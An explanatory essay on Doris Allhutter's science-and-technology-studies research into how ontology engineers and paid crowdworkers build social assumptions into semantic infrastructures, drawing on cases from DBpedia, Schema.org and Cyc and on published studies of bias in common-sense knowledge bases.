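# Doris Allhutter on the politics of ontology engineering and semantic infrastructures

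## What Allhutter studied, and the ideas behind the study

Doris Allhutter is a political scientist at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna. She works in science and technology studies, the study of how people make and live with science and technology. She argues that engineers who represent meaning for computers build particular social views into the infrastructure of AI through their everyday work of naming, sorting and linking things. She adds that this infrastructure is also built on cheap outsourced labour.

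### Ontologies and the Semantic Web

In computing, an ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, written so that software can reason with it. A hospital's ontology might have classes for drugs and diseases, and a relation "treats" that links drugs to diseases. Ontology engineering is the work of designing, building and maintaining ontologies. It belongs to knowledge representation, the branch of AI that puts knowledge into forms a computer can reason with. Practitioners still disagree about how to define ontology engineering. Beverley proposed a definition in 2026 in *Ontology Engineering Tradecraft*, and described the purpose of ontologies as making explicit "the meanings buried in datasets".

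Csaba Veres of the University of Bergen offers a small example in a paper that Acosta, Aroyo and colleagues (2013) published in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Crowdsourcing the Semantic Web*. Veres built a tool that organises a person's web bookmarks with the help of statements like these:

- A conference is a kind of meeting.
- A meeting is a kind of gathering.

The software can infer that a conference is a kind of gathering without anyone entering that link, because the "kind of" relation carries over from one link to the next. Someone who browses under "gathering" will then find a page labelled only "conference". Veres took the links from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that organizes words by sense. The test for such a link is whether native speakers of English accept the sentence "an x is a kind of y". So even in this example, which is about as uncontentious as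 one could find, the links are justified by what a certain group of speakers finds natural to say.

The Semantic Web is the project of doing this for the whole web through shared standards. The web began as linked documents for people to read. *Semantic Web Practices* defines a semantic web as one that adds structured, machine-readable meaning to the data inside the documents. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, set out the idea with two co-authors in 2001. With enough structured data, a computer would be able to determine whether a person who typed "Paris" meant the city, the perfume or the celebrity.

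Berners-Lee pictured many people each contributing a little data. Google instead launched its Knowledge Graph in 2012, a database of facts about people, places and things, and used machine learning to fill it from Wikipedia and other sources. Iliadis, Ford and colleagues (2022) trace this history in *Semantic Media*, a set of conference papers to which Allhutter contributed. Heather Ford writes there that the database held 18 billion facts within seven months of its launch. It lets Google answer "What is the capital of Australia?" directly instead of returning a list of pages, as search engines once did. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa rely on similar graphs. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that anyone can edit, held nearly 100 million items by 2022. Its licence lets companies train machine learning systems on this data without crediting anyone.

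People still build many of the underlying models by hand. Andrew Iliadis, writing in the same collection, interviewed ten of these taxonomists, ontologists and knowledge engineers, who had worked at large platform companies or internet organisations. They sounded somewhat disillusioned, and Iliadis got the impression of a "kludgy data field" behind the sleek products.

Allhutter uses the term "semantic infrastructure" for the shared foundation of linked concepts and data that machines learn meaning from and add to. Machine learning has already produced part of this foundation, and later systems learn from it, so a questionable link can end up in systems far removed from the person who made it.

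### The project

The research project was titled "Material-discursive performativity in software design". The Austrian Science Fund supported it with €339,915 from October 2013 to September 2020 through the Elise Richter career programme, although the Austrian Academy of Sciences' project page, *A socio-political approach to practices in software development*, gives the end date as November 2019. The project's international partners were Yvonne Dittrich of the University of Copenhagen and Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University.

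At the outset the subject was software development in general. Allhutter started from the observation that developers carry hidden assumptions about who will use a system and where, and that negotiation inside an organisation settles many decisions that look purely technical. She planned to take this to development teams through an approach she called "deconstructive design", which would let a team see how its own hierarchies, formal and informal, affected what it built. By the final report the focus had moved to how machines learn from language and everyday knowledge, and Allhutter had carried out ethnographic case studies in three fields of computer science:

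- the development of semantic networks, which help computers handle the meaning of everyday language;
- research on fairness in machine learning, which tries to remove bias and discrimination from systems;
- critical requirements engineering, where social perspectives become technical specifications.

Allhutter counts both fairness researchers and the makers of semantic networks among the people who build the foundation, although fairness researchers would probably describe themselves as repairing it. The concept of infrastructural power came out of the case studies and refers to the way long-standing power relations take new material form in technical systems. The project also developed Mind Scripting, a group method in which developers write and analyse short texts about their work.

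It is hard to judge how much fieldwork Allhutter did without access to Allhutter's 2019 chapter on semantic computing, which is behind the publisher's login. The Fund's record, the Academy's page and Allhutter's conference abstracts of 2014 and 2022 don't name the sites or give the number of participants, the length of the fieldwork, or the balance between observation, interviews and documents. By contrast, Iliadis's abstract, though only a few pages long, reports ten unstructured interviews conducted by internet telephone over two years, then transcribed and coded step by step. Readers of the open texts can therefore assess Allhutter's argument much better than the evidence for it, though the missing details don't mean the study is thin. More detail may have been forthcoming, since the Fund's record lists four journal articles from the project as "in preparation".

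Allhutter is better known for a 2020 study of the algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to profile job seekers. That study also came out of this grant.

### From conference talk to handbook chapter

The chapter began as a talk in New York on 15 November 2014 at The New School's *Digital Labor* (2014), a conference on paid and unpaid work online. The talk was titled "Crowd Microtasking for the Semantic Revolution: Of 'Working Ontologists' and 'High-Quality Human Components'". The activist conference brought together academics, union organisers and people who did small online tasks for a living. Its chair, Trebor Scholz, hoped it would lead to an advocacy group for the worst-off digital workers.

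In the abstract, Allhutter made two points about the Semantic Web. Ontologies relate whole areas of knowledge to one another, along with their political implications, so the people who build them take part in what the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star had called a "politics of ordering". The skilled builders were also not working alone, because the field had begun to give paid crowds the steps that software could not do. A correspondent for the art platform e-flux who attended the session noted that Allhutter's central example was Protégé, a free, open-source program for editing ontologies. An editor is worth studying because ontologists use it to create classes and relations, and whatever it makes easy or awkward to express will have some effect on the ontology.

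Over the next few years Allhutter's titles shifted toward infrastructure. A 2015 talk in Denver was called "Difference and inequality in/as infrastructures", and in the finished chapter's title "The Politics of Semantic Infrastructures" replaced the earlier references to the crowd and the revolution. The chapter appeared in May 2019 in *digitalSTS*, a handbook of twenty-five essays that Vertesi and Ribes (2019) edited for Princeton University Press. It is on pages 326 to 348, in the part on infrastructure. The handbook won the Olga Amsterdamska Award of the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology. The Fund's record lists the award among Allhutter's own honours for 2020, though it went to the whole volume.

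Both phrases in the title come from the Semantic Web community. Allhutter takes "working ontologist" from Allemang and Hendler's textbook *Semantic Web for the Working Ontologist* (2011), which she cites. The book's introduction says that its aim is not to "motivate or pitch" the Semantic Web but to provide the tools for working with it. The third edition, by Allemang, Hendler and Gandon, has chapters on good naming practices, common modelling errors and how to count the members of a class. Dean Allemang's own firm is called Working Ontologist LLC. In this usage, a working ontologist is a no-nonsense practitioner with a job to do, and Allhutter adds that ordering the world is part of that job.

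The origin of the phrase "high-quality human components" is less certain, because the exact wording can be traced only as far as Allhutter's citation. She attributes it to the 2013 International Semantic Web Conference in Sydney, where, on her account, researchers proposed using "assemblies of scalable, automatic and high-quality human components" to tackle unsolved problems such as linking names in a text to the right entities and matching one ontology to another. Lehmann (2013), in *1st Call for Papers*, expressed the same idea when announcing a workshop at that conference, writing that fully automatic techniques often fell short of the accuracy that production required, and that adding "human computation", in which people do the steps of a task that software cannot yet do, was becoming a viable remedy.

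The phrases suggest a division of labour. The working ontologist is an expert or a scientist, while the human component comes through crowdwork, small paid tasks that a platform hands out to many workers. Allhutter calls these workers "othered", meaning that the field treats them as a different sort of person from its own members. The wording alone does not establish this, because engineers call anything in a pipeline a component, including software, and don't necessarily mean it as contempt. But the 2013 phrase describes only the crowdworkers, not the ontologists, as a component.

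### Infrastructure and performativity

To connect modelling decisions to social inequality, Allhutter draws partly on Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, who argued in a 1996 article on large information systems that infrastructure exists only in relation to what people do with it. Something one group relies on without noticing can be an obstacle to another. Allhutter takes from them the point that an infrastructure accommodates some practices, people and viewpoints more than others.

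Veres's paper gives an example from Schema.org, a vocabulary that website owners use to describe their pages for search engines. In 2013 it had a general class for products but none for artefacts, and its rules gave a beach opening hours and a fax number. This suited businesses that wanted customers to find them, but left museums without a general class for objects that were not for sale, such as ancient pots.

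A more political case comes from DBpedia, a public database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The Society Pages (2015), a sociology site, reported in July of that year that DBpedia had an entry for Burma but none for Myanmar. The Burma entry had "same as" links, which are used to mark entries in different databases as standing for the same thing. The linked entries in American and British sources used the name Burma, and those based elsewhere used Myanmar. The country's rulers had changed the name in 1989, and the United States and Britain had refused to recognise the change because of reported human rights abuses, so a slow update hardly explains the missing entry. A program that follows the links will treat the names as interchangeable, but a person who knows the country only as Myanmar will find that name in DBpedia only as a synonym. This could happen without anyone at DBpedia holding a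 view on Burmese politics.

The other part, and the source of the project's title, is Karen Barad's idea of material-discursive performativity. An utterance is performative when it does something as well as describing it, as when a registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married. The philosopher Judith Butler extended this idea to gender, arguing that repeated acts produce the identity they seem only to express. Barad, a feminist theorist trained as a physicist, extended it to matter, arguing that ways of speaking and material things (instruments, bodies, machines) together produce the realities they appear merely to record. Barad writes of "intra-action" rather than "interaction" because, in Barad's view, the parts take shape through their encounter instead of existing before it, and whatever takes shape excludes other possibilities.

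Schema.org again illustrates this. Site owners had a reason to use its vocabulary, since search results showed extra details for pages with the right markup, which made people more likely to visit them. So the owner of a beach describes it in the available terms, which include opening hours. Pages that fit the terms become easier to find, other owners notice, and over time the data come to describe many places by their opening hours. It took both the categories and the search software to produce this result. Ford argues that something similar has happened on a much larger scale, with web content changing to suit the big platforms' question-and-answer formats as those platforms adopted linked data.

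A sceptic can accept all of this without Barad's theory, and explain it as a feedback loop or, as an economist would, in terms of incentives. Barad's stronger thesis is that the social and the technical have no separate existence before they meet. The example of a beach's fax number falls well short of establishing this, and Allhutter's practical claims do not seem to need it. But the theory does give a reason to watch engineers at work as well as audit finished systems for bias, because if social content enters while a system is being made, an audit at the end will find only some of it.

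The claim that a vocabulary favours some people is easier to defend than a claim about which people it favours, because any useful vocabulary suits certain uses better than others. The claim on the Academy's project page is much stronger, namely that the assumptions developers leave unexamined mostly act in accordance with society's power structures, such as those of gender and class. Schema.org favoured commerce, and the names in DBpedia followed foreign policy, but neither case has much bearing on gender or class. The stronger claim therefore needs its own evidence, and the obvious place to look is the everyday beliefs that hardly anyone thinks to contest.

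## Case one: turning common sense into formal knowledge

Writers seldom mention that people sleep at night or that a dropped glass may break, because they expect their readers to know it. Computers need such knowledge too if they are to make sense of everyday language. In her 2022 abstract, in the collection by Iliadis and colleagues, Allhutter argues that supplying this knowledge is a political matter. Her argument runs as follows:

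1. Machines need everyday knowledge, as well as specialist facts, to understand people.
2. Everyday knowledge needs no proof. It may have no scientific or expert backing, and people rely on it because hardly anyone in their time and place contests it. Allhutter calls such knowledge hegemonic.
3. Engineers turn it into axioms, statements that software treats as true and reasons from. This fixes one particular way of seeing the world.
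4. Other systems reuse the result and carry that way of seeing into new places.

Allhutter uses the example of a horse. A system that extracts everyday knowledge from text can record that a horse is an animal and that horses are commonly found in stables on farms. An image-recognition system can then use this link to identify the building in the background of a horse photograph as a stable, even though no one has labelled it. The guess will be wrong if the horse belongs to a circus, and a herder whose horses live outdoors might never have thought of a stable.

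Allhutter explains why this matters by drawing on the political theorist Brigitte Bargetz, who describes everyday practices as the way people enact power structures and therefore also as a place to resist them. Common sense guides those practices, often without anyone noticing, so whoever writes it down for machines takes part in enacting or resisting those structures. Allhutter allows that encoding common sense can shift prevailing beliefs as well as reproduce them. This is fair to engineers, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because the argument fits both an ontology that preserves the prevailing view and one that changes it.

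### A rule about gender

Ordinary logic is enough to show how axioms exclude people, without any help from Barad's theory. The following is an invented illustration, not one of Allhutter's. Suppose an ontology of people contains two axioms:

- Every person is a man or a woman (Person ⊑ Man ⊔ Woman).
- No man is a woman (Man ⊓ Woman ⊑ ⊥).

The symbols come from description logic, the kind of logic behind OWL, the Semantic Web's standard language for ontologies. They mean that the class of persons falls within the combined classes of men and women, and that the overlap between men and women is empty. A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from an ontology. It would treat a person called Alex like this:

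| What the record states | What the reasoner infers |
|---|---|
| Alex is a person | Alex is a man or a woman, but it is unknown which |
| Alex is a person and not a man | Alex is a woman |
| Alex is a person and belongs to a new class, "non-binary" | Alex is non-binary, and is also a man or a woman |
| Alex is a person and neither a man nor a woman | A contradiction: the ontology is inconsistent |

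Leaving Alex's gender blank therefore doesn't keep Alex out of the scheme. Adding a "non-binary" class doesn't help by itself either, because the ontology still allows its members to be men or women. The reasoner will infer that they are, and it won't report an error.

The contradiction appears only when the record states that Alex is neither a man nor a woman. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner can't give useful answers about anyone in the database until someone removes a statement. The rules of logic don't determine which statement to remove. An engineer could delete the axiom that every person is a man or a woman, but if many other databases rely on it, it's easier to change Alex's record.

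Real databases contain rules like this. In DBpedia, for example, nothing can be both a populated place and an architectural structure. Poirier's *Knowledge Representation in Scruffy Worlds* (2018), an ethnography based on four years of fieldwork among Semantic Web engineers and other data specialists, quotes DBpedia's co-founder Christian Bizer on an exception. Wikipedia described a tunnel in India that contained a slum, so the tunnel was also a populated place. Bizer still thought the rule worth having, because a rule that is true 98 or 99 per cent of the time catches a lot of bad data. In this case the rule leaves out slum dwellers, which fits Allhutter's view that unexamined assumptions tend to follow existing hierarchies, though this is only one example.

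DBpedia's "same as" links raised a similar problem over a person's identity. Lindsay Poirier, who wrote the ethnography, reported on The Society Pages that in July 2015 DBpedia had an entry for Bruce Jenner but none for Caitlyn Jenner, the name the former Olympic champion had taken as a transgender woman. "Same as" links connected the old entry to pages elsewhere about Caitlyn Jenner. The links are accurate, since both names refer to the same person, but they don't record which name is current. This is weaker evidence than the Burma entry, because Jenner had announced her new name only the month before and DBpedia's data may have been out of date.

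### Cyc and its "we"

Criticism of formal common sense is older than the Semantic Web. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give computers the general knowledge that specialised programs lacked. One medical program, for example, had suggested that an earlier amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy, might explain a male patient's condition. Cyc's staff read newspaper and encyclopedia articles and entered the facts in them, along with what the writers had assumed readers already knew.

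Cyc's builders called this shared knowledge "consensus reality". In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam asked who belonged to the consensus. *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo 2022) recounts her conclusion that Cyc's "we" consisted of its creators and an imagined group of healthy, sane "non-babies". Adam called their outlook "non-weird", a term borrowed from the philosopher Richard Foley. Cyc could hold different worldviews in separate "contexts", perhaps one for capitalism and another for Marxism, but Adam suspected that it would have no place for feminist economics, which counts women's unpaid work.

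Adam also complained that Cyc's builders chose examples too simple to argue about. One was that an American driver is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the speed limit. Adam objected that this hides questions about how gender, race and age affect who gets a ticket. Allhutter's horse is also too simple an example to show that much is at stake politically, and the speeding ticket shows this better.

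Cyc is proprietary, so outside critics have had to rely largely on its builders' publications and the occasional training session. Adam's critique is therefore an interpretation of how the builders described Cyc, and doesn't measure how often the system went wrong or for whom. The critique also reached people in the industry. *Common vs. Marginalized Knowledge* (2008), a blog post by an employee of Semantic Web Company, quotes a blunter version by the gender researcher Corinna Bath, in which Cyc assumes a knower who is a white, middle-class male professional. The employee worried that excluding other people's knowledge could be a "showstopper" for the Semantic Web's social goals.

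According to Provo, this applies rather less to newer projects. Wikidata can hold conflicting claims about the same thing, each with its own source, and anyone can see which account made an edit and dispute the edit. Schema.org has a short list of genders but also accepts free text, and its documentation states that it does not try to list every possibility. Neither project has to impose the rule that trapped Alex.

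But this openness makes Wikidata inconsistent and therefore harder to use, and a program that draws on it still has to choose between conflicting claims. People can now argue over what goes into the database, but Wikipedia and Wikidata favour published sources, which leaves little room for oral tradition.

### How modellers make their choices

For *Semantic Web Practices* (2024), Susan Halford and five colleagues went beyond interviewing engineers and built semantic data themselves. The team, which included sociologists and computer scientists, set out to convert two surveys into linked data: the Great British Class Survey, which defines class by social contacts and cultural tastes as well as money, and a long-running English survey of ageing. They wanted to work out the social class of people in the ageing survey using the class survey's scheme. From January 2019 to January 2020, they recorded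 their meetings, took field notes and kept every version of the code.

Because of deadlines, the team decided early on to model the class survey's questionnaire, which was quicker than modelling class, ageing and health in general. The model therefore included the questionnaire's binary gender category, which the researchers themselves call questionable, and its list of activities that mattered to followers of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu.

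The ontology then also had to work with the ageing survey, which used different terms. So the team removed Bourdieu's headings of economic, social and cultural capital and organised everything around "person" and "activity". The result looked neutral, but it was still based on a questionnaire that followers of Bourdieu had designed, and later users could not learn this from the ontology.

The team based other choices on computing power. They adopted an existing model of time because it looked efficient, but the reasoner later failed on larger amounts of data, and the researchers blamed the time model. They had to finish the work with an algorithm outside the ontology, where other Semantic Web users can't readily discover it.

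This case is good evidence that modelling choices embed views, and that those views become hard to see. But it comes from one small project, run by people who were looking for such choices and had deliberately picked a difficult topic. The gender category survived because it came with the data and time was short, which is a more mundane cause than Allhutter's emphasis on power would suggest. Allhutter could reply that old hierarchies persist in this way, without anyone having to defend them.

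People often settle disagreements by moving to a vaguer category. In *Between Meaning and Machine*, Ribes and Bowker (2009) followed earth scientists learning to build ontologies and found that codifying knowledge changed how people related to it. In Poirier's account of that research, when a group couldn't agree on a concept, ontologists sometimes advised them to "decrease the granularity" by finding a broader concept they could agree on. This lets the work continue, but the finished ontology will not show that the group disagreed.

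The ten modellers Andrew Iliadis interviewed knew about such problems. People in the field had tended to play down problems of meaning in popular articles, but the interviewees described several apparent failures. One spoke of having become "the semantic guardians". Many modellers see themselves as engineers whose job is to make data easier to find and exchange, whether or not a universal vocabulary is feasible in the long run. Ten interviews can't establish how common this attitude is, but they are evidence against the idea that modellers simply mistake their categories for the world.

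Poirier's ethnography gives stronger evidence on this point. Ora Lassila, who wrote the 2001 article on the Semantic Web with Berners-Lee, told Poirier that the project standardises how people say things but not what they can say, which he called "delayed semantic commitment". Bizer insisted that the web contains claims rather than facts, and complained that much of the community had taken a long time to accept this.

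In one example of delay, a contributor with a tourism website asked Schema.org's public mailing list in October 2011 for a new type called "activity", and the discussion went on for days. Some participants feared an endless list of activities, while others asked what the vocabulary's limits were if ordinary site owners couldn't use it to describe their pages. On its wiki, the project recommends flat lists over hierarchies because "there is no single right way to model anything".

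This is a difficulty for any account in which engineers encode common sense without noticing. But putting off a commitment doesn't remove it. A small steering group that includes members from the sponsoring search companies makes the final decisions about Schema.org, and Poirier found that an influential person or institution was behind most of the changes. Engineers also can't dispute an assumption that nobody raises. They argued about tourist activities because a site owner needed the category.

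Explicit axioms at least make objections easier to act on. Someone who dislikes the statement "every person is a man or a woman" can find it and delete it. A neural network spreads what it has learned about gender across a vast number of weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, so nobody can simply look up the offending one. On this point, the technology Allhutter criticizes seems much less worrying than the neural networks that have largely overtaken it. The Halford team's experience shows that this advantage is limited, however, because a user can inspect a category without learning why it is there or what its makers left out.

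### Bias that researchers have measured

Ethnography can show how a view gets into a knowledge base, but not how much bias the finished product contains. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured that bias in two collections of common-sense statements. ConceptNet grew out of a project that gathered such statements from web users, and GenericsKB consists of sentences from public websites. The researchers took 329 words for groups of people, defined by origin, religion, gender or profession, and found every statement about them. One program then rated each statement's sentiment, and another rated its "regard", or how favourably it portrays the group.

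The programs rated 4.5 per cent of ConceptNet's statements as positive or negative on sentiment and 3.4 per cent on regard, compared with 36.5 and 38.6 per cent for GenericsKB. ConceptNet is more structured, and its rates were about a tenth of those for GenericsKB's ordinary sentences, perhaps because its short statements leave less room for opinion. But ConceptNet still linked "lawyer" to "dishonest" and gave brainwashing as a use for a church.

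These percentages are rough, because human raters agreed with only about a third of the regard program's judgments that a ConceptNet statement was prejudiced, and about half of the sentiment program's. The method also catches the wrong kind of belief for Allhutter's purposes. It flags insults that many people would contest, such as "Lawyers are dishonest", whereas hegemonic beliefs tend to sound neutral. Neither program would probably flag "Every person is a man or a woman".

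Mehrabi and colleagues also tested whether the bias spreads, which is the part of Allhutter's argument that matters most for AI. COMeT is a language model that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet to produce new common-sense statements. It generated the claims that Muslims cause terrorism and Mexicans cause poverty. The team then removed every statement that the programs had rated positive or negative, and trained the model again:

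| Measure | Original COMeT | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment program | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard program | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral by human raters | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Quality by human raters | 55.8% | 49.9% |

Human raters noticed an improvement, but the automatic ratings hardly changed and the quality of the statements fell. Cleaning the knowledge base therefore fixed only a small part of the problem. Much of the rest probably came from the text that the underlying model, an early version of GPT, was trained on before ConceptNet.

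More recent work suggests that the problem has outlasted these resources. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) compares a well-known set of human-written sentences for testing everyday inference with new versions written by language models. The researchers looked for words that appear with "man" or "woman" more often than chance would predict. In both versions, words for men appeared with words about violence, work and physical activity. A pair needed to appear together only three times to count, so some of the individual words may be flukes, but using language models to write the sentences clearly didn't remove the stereotypes.

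Das, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, turned to the people in Wikidata, across 21 countries and regions. They hid people's occupations, trained four different algorithms on the remaining data and had a classifier guess what was missing. One of their tests of fairness was whether the classifier recognised, say, real female chemists as often as real male ones:

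P(predicted chemist | chemist, woman) = P(predicted chemist | chemist, man)

A stricter test also required equal rates of false guesses. The predictions were unfair by both age and gender for various occupations, and under all four algorithms the pattern of bias differed between the Global North and the Global South. Das and colleagues compared only men and women because Wikidata had extremely few entries for non-binary people, which shows how a gap in the data can carry over into research on bias.

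Uneven coverage probably explains more of this result than any axiom. Wikidata covers different numbers of men and women in every place the researchers studied, and an algorithm usually learns less about people who appear less often. That supports Allhutter's broader claim that infrastructure serves some people better than others, but it isn't evidence about the effect of formalising common sense.

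It is also a laboratory result, like the others. COMeT is a research model from 2019, far behind the systems people use now. Nobody in these studies followed a category from an ontology into a working product and found a person who was worse off for it. *Semantic Web Practices* offers only a hypothetical case, in which a social media platform builds biographies from Wikidata and inherits its classifications. A proper test would resemble the COMeT experiment but run on a live system, changing only the category to see who gets a different result. The companies that run such systems could do this, but outsiders know little about which ontologies they use, or how.

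## Case two: paying crowds to supply the knowledge

Encoding common sense takes an enormous number of statements, and someone has to write or check them. Specialists do this well but are expensive. Software can extract statements from text cheaply, but it can't identify the ones that are wrong. In the early 2010s, Semantic Web researchers began experimenting with paying strangers on the internet a few cents to answer simple questions.

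In July 2014, 26 researchers from this new field met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a centre for computer science seminars in Germany. In *Crowdsourcing and the Semantic Web (Dagstuhl Seminar 14282)*, Bernstein, Leimeister and colleagues (2014) wrote that semantic technologies would "always remain reliant of human input and intervention". Tasks such as modelling a domain, or noticing that two databases describe the same concept, require knowledge and a sense of context.

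The seminar led to a research manifesto, *Crowdsourcing and the Semantic Web* (2015), in which Sarasua, Simperl and colleagues expected crowds to correct the errors of automatic methods at an affordable price and to bring a wider range of minds to the work. Their "crowd" included volunteers, such as Wikidata's editors, and people playing online games that produce useful data as a by-product. Allhutter criticizes the paid part, crowdwork.

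### One task from start to finish

Jonathan Mortensen, Mark Musen and Natasha Noy of Stanford University described a series of paid experiments in the workshop proceedings that Acosta and colleagues edited. They tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could find errors in an ontology. Their final experiment used SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of medical terms.

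They first had to split the job into pieces that a person could do without seeing the rest. Ontologies suit this because much of their content consists of "kind of" links. In 54 per cent of the 296 public ontologies in BioPortal, a biomedical collection, these were the only links between classes. Each link can become a separate question, such as "Is every Heart an Organ?"

The wording of the question affected workers' accuracy. The team tried six ways of asking about links from WordNet. Workers were right 77 per cent of the time when the statement was negative, and 91 per cent when they marked a plain positive statement, like "Dog is a kind of Mammal", as true or false.

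The team then varied who could take part and what they saw, using a small ontology of anatomy:

| Who answered | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any worker | Question only | About chance |
| Workers who passed a biology test | Question only | 67% |
| Workers who passed the test | Question and definitions | 82% |
| Experts | Question and definitions | 86% |

The test had twelve questions at high-school level, and the pass mark was 50%. The gap between the workers and the experts who saw definitions was not statistically significant, but the team tested so few links that it could easily have missed a real difference.

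In the earliest experiment, the team asked 32 people to answer each set of 28 questions. Half the statements were true, so an honest worker's answers would normally be mixed, and the team excluded anyone who gave the same answer more than 23 times. This catches a worker who clicks "true" every time, but not one who clicks at random.

For SNOMED CT, the team combined the answers by majority vote. If each of n workers is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that the majority is right (for an odd n) is:

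P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

A majority vote among five workers is right about 84 per cent of the time if each worker is right 70 per cent of the time, but only about 32 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time. Voting corrects occasional individual errors but reinforces errors that most workers share, so it is a poor check on the uncontested beliefs that interest Allhutter.

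Other researchers had found seven faulty links in SNOMED CT, and the team mixed these with seven sound ones. By vote, the workers sorted the links with 88 per cent accuracy, while single workers were on average 17 per cent less accurate. This is impressive for a medical vocabulary, especially as workers who had passed a qualification test did no better than those who hadn't taken one. But the test was small, and with only fourteen links, each one changes the accuracy by about seven percentage points.

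In the first experiment, workers earned 10 cents for all 28 answers, with a bonus for good work, so the 32 sets of answers cost about $3.20 before bonuses and fees. For SNOMED CT, the team paid 2 cents an answer, or 3 cents to workers who had passed a test. At ten seconds a question, the first experiment's rate comes to about $1.29 an hour and the 2-cent rate to $7.20, just under the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Someone who spent thirty seconds on each question to read the definitions would earn $2.40 an hour at the 2-cent rate. These speeds are only illustrative, and the sums leave out bonuses and the unpaid time spent looking for tasks.

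### How the field described its workers

Researchers disagreed on how to describe the crowd. Abraham Bernstein, who helped write the manifesto, had co-written a 2012 paper on "programmable human computers", a phrase close to the "human components" in Allhutter's title. In *Crowd Work CV*, Sarasua and Thimm instead called workers "intelligent and independent beings".

The manifesto advises researchers to assume that workers have no technical background and to avoid words such as "ontology" and "class", which might confuse them. This is sensible if the aim is accurate answers, but it also means workers can finish a task without learning what they are helping to build. Sarasua and colleagues did want researchers to tell workers the purpose of a project, where its data came from and how others would use the results.

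They were also uneasy about the usual quality checks. Majority voting discards minority answers, and they pointed out that disagreement can reflect poor data or a legitimate difference in viewpoint. Another common check is to hide questions with known answers among the rest and distrust workers who get them wrong. Marco Fossati, Sara Tonelli and Claudio Giuliano used this method in the proceedings edited by Acosta and colleagues. Their workers matched parts of a sentence to roles, such as the person who tastes something, and missed 28 per cent of the hidden checks, which the three researchers considered fairly low. They acknowledged that hard checks can make honest workers disagree, and that the requester, the person who posts the task, then has to review the checks and "forgive" workers who missed them. A worker can therefore fail because the answer key is debatable, and depends on the requester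 to correct the mistake.

Milan Markovic, Peter Edwards and David Corsar of the University of Aberdeen complained in the same volume that such systems lacked transparency. They proposed recording how people carried out a task, along with their motives, skills and past performance. These records would mostly help requesters decide which workers to trust, and would do much less for a worker who wanted to know why a requester had rejected an answer.

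The manifesto's discussion of incentives is mainly about which mix of payment, games and volunteering suits each kind of task. It also addresses fairness and suggests writing labour regulations in machine-readable form so that software could check whether a project complied, but it proposes no minimum rate of pay. It leaves open whether experts should guide the crowd or review its work afterwards. The experts are in charge either way, except in some projects it mentions where the crowd helps to design the workflow.

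### Allhutter's argument

Allhutter regards this division of labour as a hierarchy, in which ontologists design the structure and crowds fill it in. The title of the 2019 chapter names both groups, but the economic argument comes from her 2022 abstract, in the collection by Iliadis and colleagues. There she cites the 2019 chapter for her ethnographic examples, but relies on other writers for her claims about labour. Those claims are:

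- Encoding everything that machines need to know is costly, so outsourcing and crowdworkers in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) play a substantial part.
- Low pay is inherent in this work because marketplaces and tools, including ontology editors, have it built in.
- Workers have unregulated hours and depend heavily on evaluation systems that they can't see into.
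- The resulting infrastructure is supposed to bring prosperity to the Global North.

Allhutter calls this an example of the "coloniality of labor", a phrase she takes from Encarnación Gutiérrez-Rodríguez's 2010 book on migration and domestic work. Coloniality refers to patterns of power that began under colonial rule and outlasted it. In labour, these patterns still affect whose work counts as skilled and whose is cheap. Allhutter also borrows the idea that such work creates a place of "exteriority", where people are treated as outsiders even though the economy depends on their labour. The Stanford experiments may be an example, since the paper names the researchers but not the people who checked the links.

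The claim about tools has some basis. In 2014, Allhutter's main example was the ontology editor Protégé, and other researchers proposed a plugin that would let its users send questions to paid crowds or game players. Sarasua and colleagues list the plugin among their examples of crowd work on ontologies. But requesters set the price, not the editing software. On the same marketplace, Mortensen's team paid more than five times as much per answer for SNOMED CT as in its first experiment. "Inherent" therefore seems too strong, though a marketplace that lets requesters offer a third of a cent makes it easy to pay too little.

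### What the workers earned and where they lived

The evidence on pay mostly supports Allhutter. In *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*, Casilli (2017) cites a 2010 estimate by John Horton and Lydia Chilton of the lowest wage that Mechanical Turk workers would accept. The median was $1.38 an hour. Actual earnings may have been higher, but if half the workers would accept less than a fifth of the US minimum wage, requesters had little reason to offer more.

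The evidence on where the workers lived is less clear. Casilli reports a study of 60,000 transactions on oDesk, a freelance marketplace, in which work flowed mainly from India and the Philippines to the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain. This fits Allhutter's account, but freelance jobs differ from the tiny tasks that ontologists handed out. Most workers on Mechanical Turk were American, although a sizeable minority lived in India, and Fossati's team used only workers in the United States, whom it paid about a third of a cent per answer. Neither Allhutter nor Casilli gives the share of ontology work done by people in the Global South, so the claim that these workers played a "substantial" role remains unproven for this field.

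Casilli prefers "coloniality" to "neocolonialism" partly because the trade in online work doesn't follow old imperial ties. France and Spain were not among the big buyers of cheap online labour. The United States bought work from Pakistan and Ukraine, which had not traditionally been in its sphere of influence, but relatively little from Latin America, where it had long intervened. Casilli adds that people who talk of neocolonialism tend to separate "immaterial" digital work in rich countries from physical work in poor ones, and to portray people in the Global South as passive.

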